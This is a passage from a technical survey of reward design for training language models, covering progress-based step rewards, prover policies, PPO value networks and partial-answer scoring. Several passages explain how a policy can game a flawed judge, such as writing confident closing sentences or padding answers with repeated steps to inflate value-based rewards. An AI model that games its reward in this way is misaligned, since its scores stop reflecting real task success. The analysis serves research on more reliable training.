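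These results count attempts and ignore computing time. Chen and colleagues' main algorithm has to solve an optimisation problem in every round, and they offer no efficient way to solve it. They did find a simpler algorithm for tasks where each action has a fixed consequence, as when a language model adds text to its prefix. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) compares learning from worked solutions with learning from answers alone, so it concerns examples to copy rather than scores. For one family of models with d parameters, learning takes about d/ε examples with the working shown and d²/ε without it, though efficient algorithms may need more.

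The final scores also have to be right on average. Random errors average out, but if a judge gives 0.2 extra to any answer that ends with a confident sentence, the fitted function will correctly trace the 0.2 to that sentence, and the policy will learn to write such sentences. More data only makes the estimate of the judge's mistake more precise. A separate judge of steps could help if it didn't share the bias, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

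Similar conditions apply to training a judge. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a judge that writes out its reasoning before predicting whether a solution is right, and is rewarded only for the prediction. If the judge predicts well, its reasoning must contain information about which steps are valid, provided that it can't guess the result from superficial clues and that the validity of the steps largely determines the result. The last condition holds less well when a reasoning model abandons or repairs many wrong steps.

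### Which step scores are safe to use as rewards

A trainer that can sample rollouts from any prefix can use the final check to score steps without human labels. The trainer can then reward either the value of each prefix or the progress made by each step. Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding progress is safe, whichever policy is used to measure it.

Call the policy being trained π and the policy that defines the scores μ. Along an attempt by π, the progress measured under μ adds up, on average, to the average reward of π minus the average reward of μ. The second term is the same whatever π does, so the policy with the highest total progress also has the highest reward. (This is the shaping theorem with μ's value as the potential.)

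That guarantee weakens quickly when the scores are estimates. If their typical error is e, the trained policy can fall short of the best by up to 2H√C · e, where C again measures coverage. With H = 10 steps, C = 4 and e = 0.02, the bound is 0.8, which guarantees little on a pass-or-fail task because the largest possible shortfall is 1.

Values can mislead training even when they are exact. In Jia and colleagues' counterexample, the first move leads to room B or room C and earns nothing. The best second move earns 1 in B and 2/3 in C. The scores are the values of a policy that moves badly in both rooms and would earn 0 in B and 1/2 in C.

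| Route, with the best second move | True reward | Sum of values | Sum of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through B | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through C | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A learner that maximises the sum of values goes through C and loses a third of the reward, because it is credited 1/2 for entering a promising room and then credited again for what it earns there. Feedback based on progress avoids this double counting by subtracting the 1/2 from the credit for the second move.

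In longer tasks, rewarding the same progress twice encourages the policy to add steps that don't advance the solution. In the algebra problem from the first section, a judge values the prefix at 0.30 after the policy restates the problem and at 0.75 after it substitutes u. Suppose the policy then writes out the easy equation five more times, and the judge gives 0.75 each time.

| Attempt | Sum of values | Sum of progress |
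|---|---|---|
| Substitutes, then gives the right answer | 2.05 | +0.70 |
| Substitutes, repeats the equation five times, then gives the right answer | 5.80 | +0.70 |
| Substitutes, repeats the equation five times, then gives a wrong answer | 4.80 | −0.30 |

The wrong answer with the repetitions earns more than twice as much as the direct right answer, and it would still earn more if a right answer got 1 extra point. If steps are rewarded for progress instead, the repetitions earn nothing.

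### Choosing whose progress to measure

Setlur and colleagues' *Rewarding Progress*, which the first section introduced, turns progress into a practical training signal. If the trainer measures progress under the policy itself, the scores add nothing on average, because ordinary training on final results already credits each step in this way. (VinePPO uses such scores to make that credit less noisy.) Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress under a second policy, the *prover*, and give each step the credit

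Q(s, a) + α · A(s, a),

where Q is the trained policy's own chance of success after step a, A is the prover's progress, and α is a weight.

A prover that always fails or always succeeds registers no progress (see the first section), so a useful one must have intermediate strength. Setlur and colleagues get such provers by giving the policy K tries and counting a success if any try is right. If the policy succeeds with probability q, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. Suppose the policy succeeds 40 percent of the time after a good step and 15 percent after a bad one.

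| Prover | Success after the good step | Success after the bad step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The policy itself | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Best of 4 tries | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Best of 32 tries | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Always succeeds | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The right number of tries, K, depends on the problem. If the policy's chances of success after the two steps were 1 percent and 0.2 percent, 32 tries would distinguish the steps better than four.

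Jia and colleagues present their theorem as a justification for this approach, but it covers a learner that maximises the sum of the progress scores. Setlur and colleagues' formula credits each step only with its own progress, not with the prover's later scores. This lets the prover influence training, but the prover's scores no longer cancel. Suppose step X leaves the policy with a 0.90 chance of success and step Y with 0.80, while the prover's progress is −0.05 for X and +0.05 for Y. With α = 3, the weight that Setlur and colleagues used for their larger trained model, X gets 0.75 and Y gets 0.95, so training favours the worse step.

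The formula also changes the explanation for why a policy rewarded with a strong prover's values learned to rephrase questions. Within a single state, value and progress differ by a constant, which acts as a baseline and doesn't alter the average update. Setlur and colleagues therefore attribute the rephrasing to noise. In their account, when the policy samples only a few steps, rephrasing earns a positive reward, and the policy converges on it before sampling anything better. All four solutions they print open with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and rush to an answer, and at least two of the answers are wrong.

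### When a weaker prover can help

Setlur and colleagues give two conditions for a useful prover. Its progress scores must vary enough across the steps that the policy might take, and they must not conflict too much with the policy's own scores. A prover that is weaker than the policy can still help if its scores separate the policy's steps more widely than the policy's own scores do, and if the prover and policy differ enough in how they value those steps. Setlur and colleagues' theorem then guarantees an improvement that grows with the square of the gap in overall performance between the prover and the policy.

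The theorem can't be quite right in this form. Its proof starts from an identity in which the gain from an update equals the old policy's own progress, averaged over the steps that the new policy takes. If the old policy does equally well after every possible step, its progress is always zero, and so is the gain, however much the prover's scores differ between steps. For a small update, the identity makes the gain proportional to the variance of the policy's progress plus α times the average product of the policy's progress and the prover's. The prover's scores therefore have to be higher, on the whole, for the steps where the policy makes more progress. If they are, wider differences between the prover's scores speed up learning.

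The algebra problem shows how this could work with a weak prover. Suppose a strong policy succeeds 97 percent of the time after substituting u and 93 percent after multiplying out. Noise can easily hide this difference of 0.04. If the weak prover succeeds 75 and 10 percent of the time after the same steps, its difference is 0.65 in the same direction. With α = 1, adding the prover's progress makes the push towards substituting about 17 times as strong. If the prover had instead succeeded more often after the step that was worse for the strong policy, the push would have been towards that step.

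### Results in search and training

Setlur and colleagues first tested the idea on a toy task with nearly exact scores, so errors in a learned judge couldn't affect the result. A policy had to write ten symbols containing a hidden sequence of five, and earned a reward only for the complete sequence. With a suitable prover, the policy reached 100 percent success in 350 updates, while training on the final reward alone was ineffective. Much weaker or stronger provers gave almost no benefit.

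They then fine-tuned Google's Gemma models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on the MATH collection of competition problems. They also trained a judge to predict the prover's progress, which avoided running the prover during beam search. This search samples three next steps from each partial solution and keeps the partial solutions with the highest combined scores. The baseline was best-of-N selection with an outcome reward model.

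With a best-of-4 prover, the search was 8 to 10 percent more accurate than the baseline. According to the paper's summary, it also used 1.5 to 5 times less computation, but the results section gives 10 times less for the two smaller models and 5 times less for the largest. Search with the policy's values alone needed about eight times as much computation as search with the combined score. The combined score also predicted the final result better than the policy's values did, especially early in a solution.

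For the 2-billion-parameter model, a best-of-4 prover beat both best-of-2 and best-of-32. When the three models served as one another's provers, the 27-billion-parameter model did best with the weaker 9-billion-parameter model as its prover.

In earlier training experiments, automated step judges had improved on outcome reward models by only 1 to 2 percent. Setlur and colleagues trained the two smaller models, starting from versions already fine-tuned on their own correct solutions. Adding the prover's progress to the reward raised accuracy by 11 percent for the 2-billion model and 15 percent for the 9-billion one. Both gains were more than 7 percent larger than the gains from rewarding final results alone, and the 2-billion model needed only about a sixth as many updates to reach the same accuracy as it did with final results alone. The 2-billion prover worked best for both models, although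 both models overtook it within a few updates.

The trained policies also explored more widely. For every N up to 128, the 2-billion-parameter model's chance of getting at least one of N answers right was over 7 percent higher than after training on final results. With 64 or more answers, the model trained on final results did worse on this measure than the original fine-tuned model, probably because its answers had become too similar.

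The sixfold reduction in attempts doesn't account for the computation needed to train the judge. The judge's training set for each policy had over 300,000 prefixes, each with a value estimated from 20 rollouts, or about 6 million partial solutions in total. The training run for the 2-billion-parameter model used 10,000 batches of 32, or about 320,000 attempts. Reusing the judge for several policies would offset some of the extra computation, but for a single run it far exceeds what the reduction in attempts saves.

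These gains are consistent with Jia and colleagues' theorem, because the judge learned only from checks of final answers. It used many more rollouts and no human step labels. This fits their suggestion that any practical advantage of process feedback comes from the limits of current algorithms, not from information missing from the final results.

The gains from SHAPE, described in the previous section, give some independent support to weak provers, since a policy that must answer immediately is usually weaker than one that can keep reasoning. SHAPE is an imperfect test, though, because some of its accuracy gain could come from its length penalty. Setlur and colleagues leave open how to choose a prover as the policy improves. Their judge kept helping after its prover had become weaker than the policy, but they couldn't test a prover that was updated during training.

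## Measurements of value networks on partial solutions

Setlur and colleagues needed about 6 million partial solutions to train a judge for one policy. A value network takes much less computation, because it learns from the attempts that training produces anyway and can score every prefix of an answer in a single pass. Several teams have compared these scores with rollout success rates and found that value networks predict fairly well which attempts will succeed, but are poor at identifying which step changed an attempt's chances.

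### How a value network learns

*Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), a standard algorithm for training language models, limits how much each update can change the policy and trains a value network (or *critic*) alongside it. The network usually starts as a copy of a language model, but it predicts the final reward instead of the next token. After each attempt, the trainer adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its prediction at every token and the reward the attempt earned.

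All the prefixes in one attempt therefore have the same target. In the failed algebra attempt from the first section, the target right after the substitution is 0, although the true value there was 0.75. The network can still learn the true value, because the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average of the targets over all attempts that continue from that prefix. But a language model rarely writes the same hundred tokens twice, so a long prefix usually has only one target, and the network has to infer from similar prefixes how much each step mattered.

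Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) write in *GRPO-λ* that the value network has to catch up with a policy that is already competent when reinforcement learning begins. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the network also needs 112 gigabytes of memory during training. Many developers have dropped it for methods such as *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), whose baseline is the average reward over several attempts at the same problem. That average estimates the value at the start of an answer, but not at later prefixes.

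### How λ mixes predictions with results

PPO turns the network's predictions into credit for each token through *generalized advantage estimation*, the method of Schulman and colleagues that uses the second discount λ. Let V(sₜ) be the prediction before token t and rₜ the reward the token earns, which is zero until the last one. Language-model trainers usually leave out the ordinary discount γ, so the surprise at each token is

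δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

and the token's credit is

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

This sum is also a weighted average of simpler estimates, each of which uses the prediction a certain number of tokens ahead in place of the final result. The average distance ahead is 1/(1 − λ) tokens, or 20 tokens at λ = 0.95. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes 0.95 as a common starting point for λ.

At λ = 1, the credit is the final reward minus V(sₜ), so the prediction is only a baseline and its errors add noise but no bias. When λ is below 1, errors in the later predictions bias the credit. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than noise. A trainer can average out noise by collecting more attempts, but bias can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited data.

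The final reward also counts for less the further away it is:

| Tokens until the reward | Weight at λ = 0.95 | Weight at λ = 0.99 | Weight at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | below 10⁻²² | 0.00004 | 1 |

With λ = 0.95, a token 100 places from the end gets almost all its credit from changes in the network's predictions over the next few dozen tokens. Training then works only if those predictions rise and fall at the right tokens.

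### Comparing predictions with fresh rollouts

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested value networks in PPO runs with two models, DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B, on the competition problems in MATH and the grade-school problems in GSM8K. They estimated the true value of a prefix as the success rate of 256 rollouts sampled from it, which has a typical error of at most 0.03. The results below are for the larger model on MATH.

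The VinePPO paper counted a value network's prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the success rate of solutions continued from the same prefix. The share of correct predictions started low and rose to about 65 percent during training. VinePPO replaces the network with the average of nine fresh rollouts from each prefix, and 70 to 90 percent of those averages were correct.

An average of nine rollouts could not be this accurate on prefixes whose outcome was still uncertain. If the true value is 0.5, the closest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9, both more than 0.05 away. Most prefixes must therefore have been close to certain success or certain failure, where even a few rollouts agree. These should be easy cases, but the network often rated nearly hopeless prefixes as good, and it also made the opposite mistake.

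The team also sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the network gave its highest prediction to the best one. The network's accuracy stayed close to the 20 percent expected from guessing for most of training and improved only slightly, while the rollout averages consistently identified the best step.

However, the networks looked well trained by the usual measure, *explained variance*, on which they scored between 0.7 and 0.9. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the true values, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the overall average.

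A network can have high explained variance and still be useless for choosing a step. Suppose that true values have a standard deviation of 0.4 across all prefixes, largely because some problems are easier than others, while the values of the five next steps from any one prefix typically differ from their average by 0.1. A network that predicts this average for all five steps has an explained variance of 1 − 0.01/0.16 ≈ 0.94, but its predictions can't be used to rank the steps because they are all the same.

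The network's errors also grew as the solution progressed, while the rollout averages became more accurate because the result was increasingly settled. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the network memorises the openings of solutions, which resemble its training data, and fails to generalise to the more varied text that follows. Their results at different sampling temperatures, which control how varied a model's answers are, fit this explanation. PPO training broke down at the highest temperature tested, while VinePPO learned faster as the temperature rose.

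### What replacing the network gained

VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and the other methods tested, for both models and both problem sets. The gap was wider on MATH, the harder set. The extra rollouts made each update slower, but VinePPO needed fewer updates to match PPO's best accuracy.

| Model, on MATH | Seconds per update, PPO | Seconds per update, VinePPO | Reduction in updates | Reported reduction in time |
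|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times | 1.5 times |

For the smaller model, the average update times imply a saving closer to 1.9 times than 3.0. Increasing the number of rollouts per prefix from one to three to nine with this model raised accuracy and reduced the total time needed to reach a given accuracy, although each update took longer.

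These gains don't show that the network's errors had misled the policy. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO worked best with λ = 1, out of values from 0.95 to 1, and at that setting the errors only add noise. VinePPO also changes how steps are credited, as well as where the values come from. It credits each step with the difference between the rollout averages before and after it, while PPO at λ = 1 uses the final result of the attempt. From a prefix with a 50% chance of success, the final result has a standard deviation of 0.5 around even a perfect prediction. If a step leaves that chance unchanged, the difference between two nine-rollout averages has a standard deviation of only 0.24. PPO's credit would therefore have been noisier than VinePPO's even with a perfect network.

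### Why PPO collapsed on long answers

The answers in the VinePPO study were at most 1,024 tokens long, but reasoning models write many thousands. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, used PPO's usual settings to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME problems. Its accuracy fell from the start, and its answers became much shorter. They traced the collapse to the common practices of initializing the value network from a reward model and setting λ to 0.95.

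The reward model had learned to score only finished answers, so it gave early prefixes low scores just because they were incomplete. Its predictions rose as an answer grew, even if the answer's chances of success had not improved, so every token looked like progress. Yuan and colleagues found that the earliest tokens received the most undeserved credit, and concluded that this favoured short answers.

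An invented example shows one way this could happen. From some prefix, a policy succeeds 50 percent of the time if it reasons for another 1,000 tokens, and 30 percent of the time if it answers with its next token. The network predicts 0.1 at this point, and its prediction would rise steadily to 0.5 by the end of the longer solution. The average credit for answering at once is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. At λ = 1, the credit for continuing is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so training favours more reasoning. At λ = 0.95, the distant reward has almost no weight. The credit for continuing is then only about 0.008, which comes from small rises in the prediction over the next few dozen tokens, so training favours the early answer.

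The low λ also affected the value network. In standard PPO, the network's training target is its current prediction plus the estimated credit, so the final reward's weight shrinks at the same rate in the target as in the credit. A thousand tokens from the end, the network learns almost entirely from its own predictions for later tokens, and any errors in them spread to its predictions for earlier ones.

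Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO, addresses each problem. *Value pretraining* freezes the policy, samples answers from it and trains the value network on their final results before reinforcement learning begins. *Decoupled* estimation then uses λ = 1 to compute the network's targets and a lower λ to assign credit when updating the policy. The AIME scores below were measured with answers limited to about 8,000 tokens.

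| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| VC-PPO without decoupling | 29.4% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% |

With twice the length, VC-PPO reached 48.8 percent and GRPO 38.9. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, GRPO was slightly ahead.

A separate experiment kept λ at 1 for the network and varied it for the policy. The AIME score was 34.3 percent at 0.9, 41.3 at 0.95, 41.9 at 0.99 and 29.4 at 1. Unlike in the VinePPO study, accepting some bias in exchange for less noise improved the score. The AIME and GPQA scores at λ = 1 match those of VC-PPO without decoupling, which suggests that the version without decoupling used λ = 1 for both the network and the policy. If so, the improvement from 29.4 to 41.9 reflects the lower noise in the policy's credit, and the experiment doesn't measure how much the decay harmed the network.

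Yuan and colleagues also argue that any value function can be used in the policy's update without adding bias. For λ below 1, this contradicts Schulman and colleagues' analysis, because errors in the later predictions can still favour the wrong token. Training the network at λ = 1 should make those errors smaller, but any that remain can still bias the update.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, built on these repairs and made λ depend on the length l of the answer:

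λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l)

This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000, so the average lookahead is always a twentieth of the answer. But the final reward's weight at the first token is still only about two billionths for any long answer, so the credit there depends on the value network as much as before.

VAPO raised the same base model to 60 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 5 percent for ordinary PPO and 50 percent for DAPO, a strong method without a value network. Three repeated runs all peaked at 60 to 61 percent. The score fell to 11 percent without value pretraining, 33 percent without decoupling, and 45 percent without the length-dependent λ. Some of the lead over DAPO comes from training the policy to imitate its own correct answers, which does not involve the value network. Without this training, VAPO scored 54 percent.

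### Whether predictions move in the right direction

A high final score doesn't show whether the network distinguishes good steps from bad ones. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this directly for Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model. At five stages of PPO training, they took 512 answers, marked nine points in each from 10 to 90 percent of its length, and sampled up to 128 rollouts from every point. They checked whether the network's prediction and the rollouts' success rate moved in the same direction between neighbouring points.

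The network got the direction of change right 50.3 percent of the time at the first stage and 45.9 percent at the last, no better than chance. In one answer, the success rate fell by 0.99 after the policy's output incorrectly stated that an equation had only one solution, but the network's prediction rose by 0.04.

Part of the poor score must come from noise in the rollouts, since small changes in the success rate can be due to chance. But when Wang and colleagues trained a standard network for a fixed policy and kept only changes larger than the estimated error, the network still scored just 51.2 percent.

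Other recent measurements agree. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that predictions often stay nearly flat where rollout success rates change sharply, which it calls *value flattening*. The effect also appeared in a simple maze game, where the predictions became smoother as the maze grew. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the predicted value doesn't fall at an error that later produces a contradiction. It attributes this to the network's purpose, which is to predict final success, not whether a step is correct. That can be only part of the explanation, because an error that the policy won't repair lowers the chance of success as soon as the policy makes it.

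Value networks are better at comparing whole attempts than at choosing among partial solutions to the same problem. In *Privy to the Foil* (2026), an ordinary PPO network valued a prefix from a successful attempt above one from a failed attempt 78 percent of the time near the end of the answers. It scored only about 15 percent, on a scale corrected for guessing, at picking the most promising of several prefixes at a similar stage of the same problem. A redesigned network scored 94 percent on the first test and 50 percent on the second.

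Wang and colleagues changed how the network represents value. By Bayes' rule, each new token multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of its probability in successful attempts to its probability in failed ones. In the algebra example, substituting u raises the chance of success from 0.30 to 0.75 and the odds from 3/7 to 3, so the policy must make that substitution seven times as often in successful attempts as in failed ones. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, so TPPO's network outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the total into a probability. It learns from the same final results as before, with no extra rollouts or step labels.

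Average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems rose:

| Model | GRPO | PPO | VAPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.4% | 34.6% | 32.0% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.5% | 37.5% | 37.6% | 45.9% |

VAPO had no clear advantage over PPO in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Their models were much smaller than those in the original VAPO study, and they ran PPO with λ = 1, which avoids losing the reward signal on long answers.

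It is less clear why TPPO helps so much. With the policy fixed, TPPO's value network got the direction of change right 52.7 percent of the time, against 50.5 percent for a standard one. During training the gap was 4 to 7 percentage points, partly because PPO's score fell. Wang and colleagues also report that the sign of TPPO's credit agreed with a rollout-based reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often, but this is weak evidence of better tracking. At λ = 1 the credit is the final result minus the prediction, so any prediction between 0 and 1 gives successes positive credit and failures negative credit, however inaccurate it is. TPPO's predictions always lie in that range, while a standard network's can fall outside it.

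More of TPPO's gain may come from the better overall level of its predictions. On AIME answers, they were closer to the rollout averages at every position, which reduces noise even when λ is 1. The training loss also mattered. TPPO did badly with the squared error that PPO normally uses, and switching a standard network to *cross-entropy* loss, which heavily penalises confident wrong probabilities, produced part of the improvement. Wang and colleagues tested no model above 9 billion parameters.

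*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) defends the standard value network and attributes PPO's instability to how trainers update the network. After good pretraining, the network in its experiments forecast success about as accurately from cut-off answers as from complete ones. Training a policy with these forecasts as a continuous reward gave higher accuracy than PPO with a real answer check. The experiments covered one family of models, at 4 billion parameters, on mathematics. The results don't conflict with the finding about steps, because a network can forecast an attempt's result well without detecting when the chances of success changed. Some developers still use value networks to train large models. *S3AC* (2026) lists two recent projects that use PPO, with one attempt per problem, to train large mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of their parameters for each token.

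### Why the highest score is usually too high

When a trainer keeps only the option a judge scores highest, that score tends to be too high, even if the judge's errors average zero. Suppose five possible next steps all have a true value of 0.5, and the judge estimates each from 25 rollouts, with a typical error of 0.1. Each estimate is 0.5 on average, but the highest of the five averages about 0.62 because it is the one with the most favourable error.

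Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this *selection bias* (or *maximisation bias*) in Q-learning, which updates each estimate using the highest estimate for the next state. If n actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the highest estimate is too high by an average of

ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

A typical error of 0.1 corresponds to ε = 0.173, so five actions give an upward bias of 0.115. The bias is largest when the actions are equally good, and disappears when the best action leads by so much that errors can't make another action score higher.

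In Q-learning, the excess becomes part of the target for the preceding state, where the learner again picks the highest estimate, so the errors can build up. Thrun and Schwartz analyzed the worst case for a 60-step task with five actions and a reward of 1 at the goal, and calculated that learning should fail unless ε is below about 0.009. They also trained networks to steer a simulated robot, and some of the learned values were too high by 10 or more, although no reward exceeded 1.

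The bias affects PPO less because PPO follows the tokens the policy sampled and doesn't take the maximum over estimates. It does affect searches that keep the highest-scoring partial solutions, and any trainer who then uses the winning score as an estimate of value. A milder form can arise in PPO when λ is below 1, because training makes overrated steps more common until new results correct the network.

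In 2010 Hado van Hasselt proposed a remedy, the *double estimator*, which uses one set of samples to choose an option and a separate set to estimate its value. With 50 rollouts per step, a trainer could pick the step that scores highest on the first 25 and estimate its value from the other 25. For the five equal steps, that estimate would average 0.5, their true value. If one step is better than the rest, the trainer will sometimes pick a different one, so the estimate will average less than the best step's value.

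## Measurements of scores given to the beginning of an answer

Many developers score the beginning of an answer with an outcome reward model, which has learned only from finished answers, instead of training a value network. An outcome reward model usually learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt in which someone has marked the better one, and training pushes the better answer's score above the other's. This training doesn't determine what score an unfinished answer should get, but the model will return a score for any text.

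### Why developers score openings

Best-of-N selection spends most of its computation on answers it discards. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, note that N may have to be 1,000 or more to compete with the best trained models, which takes dozens of processors. Their method starts many more answers than one processor's memory could hold if all of them were finished. When the memory is nearly full, a reward model scores the unfinished answers, the program drops the lowest-scoring half, and the rest continue until the memory fills again. With one pairing of language model and reward model, a single processor reached scores that ordinary best-of-N needed 16 to 32 processors to match.

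In their example, a user asks how to hack into a bank account. The opening of an answer that refuses scores 2.92, and the opening of one that starts to explain scores −1.88. The finished answers score 8.19 and −0.50, so the order is the same. The team also generated 1,000 answers to a single prompt and scored each after 256 tokens. Stopping every answer that scored below the eventual winner at that point would have saved 85.5 percent of the tokens without losing the winner. In practice, the winner's opening score isn't known in advance, so the cutoff has to be a guess.

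Other developers use scores for the beginning of an answer to steer the rest as the model writes it, often with beam search. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) uses process reward models to add early stopping to such searches.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an answer's rank based on its opening need not match its final rank. *TreeBoN* (2024), which builds a tree search on the same idea, tracks a reward model's scores sentence by sentence and calls the partial scores "chaotic". In one example, one sentence raised the score by 3.70 and another lowered it by 2.66. An answer with a low score partway through could still finish with a very high one.

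### Two measurements that seem to disagree

In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on HH-RLHF, a collection of dialogues with pairs of replies, where people marked the better reply in each pair. They cut both replies to the same length and checked whether the opening of the better reply got the higher score. It did in 57 percent of pairs with 5 tokens of each reply and in 60 percent with 50 tokens, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

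Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, where they describe partial scores as "strongly predictive" of final ones. Using 50 prompts from the same collection, they generated answers in up to four blocks of 32 tokens and compared the score after each block with the finished answer's score. The *Pearson correlation*, which is 1 when two sets of numbers lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation, rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third.

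The choice of judge is unlikely to explain the gap, since both studies included the small reward model DeBERTa-v3-large-v2. Quamar and colleagues compared a judge's score for the opening of an answer with its score for the full answer, whereas Xie and colleagues compared two different answers and took the correct order from people who had read both in full.

The blockwise study also measured *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.42 after the first block and 0.84 after the third, which means about 71 percent and 92 percent of pairs were already in their final order. But the final order is the judge's own, and people often disagree with it. In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (Nath, Slack and colleagues, 2024), a standard 8-billion-parameter reward model trained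 on this collection picked the better of two complete replies only 68 percent of the time.

Suppose a judge's opening scores match its final order in 71 percent of pairs, its final order matches people's in 68 percent, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. The opening scores then match people's order when both comparisons are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.71 × 0.68 + 0.29 × 0.32, or about 58 percent of pairs. That is close to what Xie and colleagues found. The calculation is rough because it combines different judges and answers, but it shows that both results can be right. It also suggests that 100 percent, the ideal given by Xie and colleagues, is the wrong standard. A judge that matches people's order in 68 percent of pairs after reading the whole reply loses only 8 percentage points if it reaches 60 percent after 50 tokens.

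The first 5 tokens of a reply give little to judge. Two replies may both begin "I'm sorry to hear that", and this measure treats a tie as a failure. When GPT-4 compared the openings instead, it agreed with the final order less than 45 percent of the time at 5 tokens, probably because it was allowed to call identical openings equal.

The high correlations are also less impressive than they look. Suppose a judge marks each of four blocks separately and adds up the marks, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The first block's mark would have a correlation of 0.5 with the total, because it makes up a quarter of the total's variance and the correlation is the square root of that share. A judge therefore needs no foresight about the remaining three blocks to reach the measured 0.51. After three blocks, the hypothetical judge would reach 0.87. The measured 0.97 is higher, but any answer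 that ends within 96 tokens is already complete at that point, so its two scores are identical. If the correlations pool answers to different prompts, prompts that get low scores whatever the answer also raise them.

### Why a weak score can still help a search

A correlation of 0.51 is enough to make early stopping work. Suppose the opening scores and final scores of 1,000 answers each follow a bell curve and have this correlation. The answer with the highest final score has about a 97 percent chance of being in the top half after the first block, so a program that drops the bottom half will rarely lose it. If the program instead drops 90 percent of the answers, it keeps the best one only about two times in three. The opening scores put two randomly chosen answers in the right final order about 67 percent of the time. A search only needs to keep a few good answers out of many, so it can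 tolerate errors that would matter to someone comparing two drafts.

Quamar and colleagues found such a benefit. Their search samples several versions of each block, keeps the one with the highest score and continues from there. They compared it with best-of-30 using the same token budget. GPT-4.1 judged how often each method's answers were less harmful than those of the unguided model. On HH-RLHF, the blockwise search did better than best-of-30 for all eight language models. For Llama-3.1-8B, it won 78 percent of comparisons with the unguided model, while best-of-30 won 69 percent.

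These figures come from a search that samples most heavily at the start, for example 64 versions of the first block, then 32, 16 and 8. For seven of the eight models, this did better on average than the reverse order. Quamar and colleagues explain that the scores of competing versions differ most in the first block. The average variance falls by nearly 46 percent in the second block and by more than 75 percent by the fourth. The search therefore relies most on the judge at the point where the judge's scores predict the final score least well. This can still work for harmful requests, because an answer that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. It would be riskier for a mathematics problem, where a promising opening can still lead to a wrong answer.

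### Where the text is cut

A judge that sees only "You should never mix" cannot tell whether the advice is good, but a few more words can make it clear. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, argue that outcome reward models score openings inaccurately mainly because developers cut the text at arbitrary points. Their method, CARDS, cuts where the *entropy* of the language model's next-token predictions is high, meaning that many tokens are plausible. Entropy tends to be low in the middle of a phrase and high at the start of a new one, so the text before each cut is usually a complete thought.

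On HH-RLHF, scores for openings cut in this way correlated more closely with full-answer scores than scores for openings cut at fixed lengths did. The judge also picked the better of two replies almost as accurately from these openings as from the full text. CARDS samples one segment at a time and resamples it if the score is too low. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, CARDS took about a third as long as best-of-20, and the reward model, GPT-4 and Claude 3 all scored its answers higher.

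A simpler rule, cutting at full stops instead of using entropy, may work equally well. When Li and colleagues tried it, the answers scored slightly higher with all three judges, for example 7.80 against 7.66 out of 10 with GPT-4. This took 54 percent more calls to the models, and some of the improvement may come from the extra sampling. The result still suggests that the cut should come where a thought is complete, and that entropy can find a suitable place with fewer calls.

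Li and colleagues go further and propose that, at such cuts, a reward model's score approximates the opening's value. But they also found that longer openings got higher scores on average, and CARDS raises its acceptance threshold as the answer grows to allow for this. True values would not rise this way, because the value of an opening is the average of the values one segment later. Over many answers from the same model, the average value therefore stays the same at every length. A score can correlate strongly with the final result and still be too low for every opening.

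This drift does no harm when a program compares openings of equal length, because it affects them all alike, but it matters when lengths differ. Sun and colleagues' method compares short, finished answers with the openings of longer ones, which gives the finished answers an advantage if unfinished text scores low. The same drift contributed to the collapse of PPO on long answers when the value network was copied from a reward model.

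### A condition that useful judges break

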